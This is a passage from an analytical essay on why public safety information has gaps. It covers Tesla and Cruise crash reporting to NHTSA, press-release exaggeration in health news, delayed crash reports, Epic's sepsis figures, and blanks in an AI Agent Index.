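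### Why the gaps exist

Secrecy best explains why Tesla's public reports lack written accounts. Its competitors fill in the same form under the same rules and publish theirs, so the omission is Tesla's choice. Secrecy explains less about why mileage is missing. Most companies would probably withhold those figures, but NHTSA could require them in every report, as it did with Cruise, and hasn't.

The health stories suggest that secrecy is only part of the reason news stories leave out error rates and test conditions. Many of them covered research whose results anyone could look up in a journal, and most still did badly on benefits, harms and evidence. Limited space, deadlines and reporters' training must also account for part of the gap, as must a preference for striking single events, such as a crash, over the millions of miles driven without one.

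Relying on company statements also measurably affects news coverage. Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases about health research from British universities with 668 news stories based on them. When a release exaggerated its advice to readers, 58 percent of the stories did too, compared with 17 percent when it didn't. The study was not an experiment, and some topics may lead press officers and reporters alike to exaggerate. But the Cruise coverage fits the pattern, since the company's version was the main one available for three weeks. Reporters did better when they had their own evidence, as with the cameras on Austin's school buses or Electrek's use of local crash reports.

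Sometimes the company itself doesn't know that a crash has happened. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, lists more than 120 crash reports that may have been late, many by several months. The agency had early indications that faulty communication equipment in some cars had delayed news of crashes. It asked Tesla for a history of failures in its data systems and asked whether customers had reported crashes that never reached NHTSA. Late reports distort trends even if every crash is eventually counted. If one crash report in five arrives six months late, the data for the latest six months will always show 20 percent fewer crashes than occurred.

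More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging when the company spoke to officials on 3 October, so ignorance can't explain what it told them. But a company can publish an accurate figure without knowing how little it will apply to its customers, as Epic did when it counted sepsis cases by billing records. Ignorance may also explain many of the blanks in the AI Agent Index, because a developer that never tested its agent has no results to hide. Outsiders can't tell an untested agent from one with embarrassing results. Regulators could easily fix this by making developers write "not tested" or "withheld" wherever they now leave a blank.
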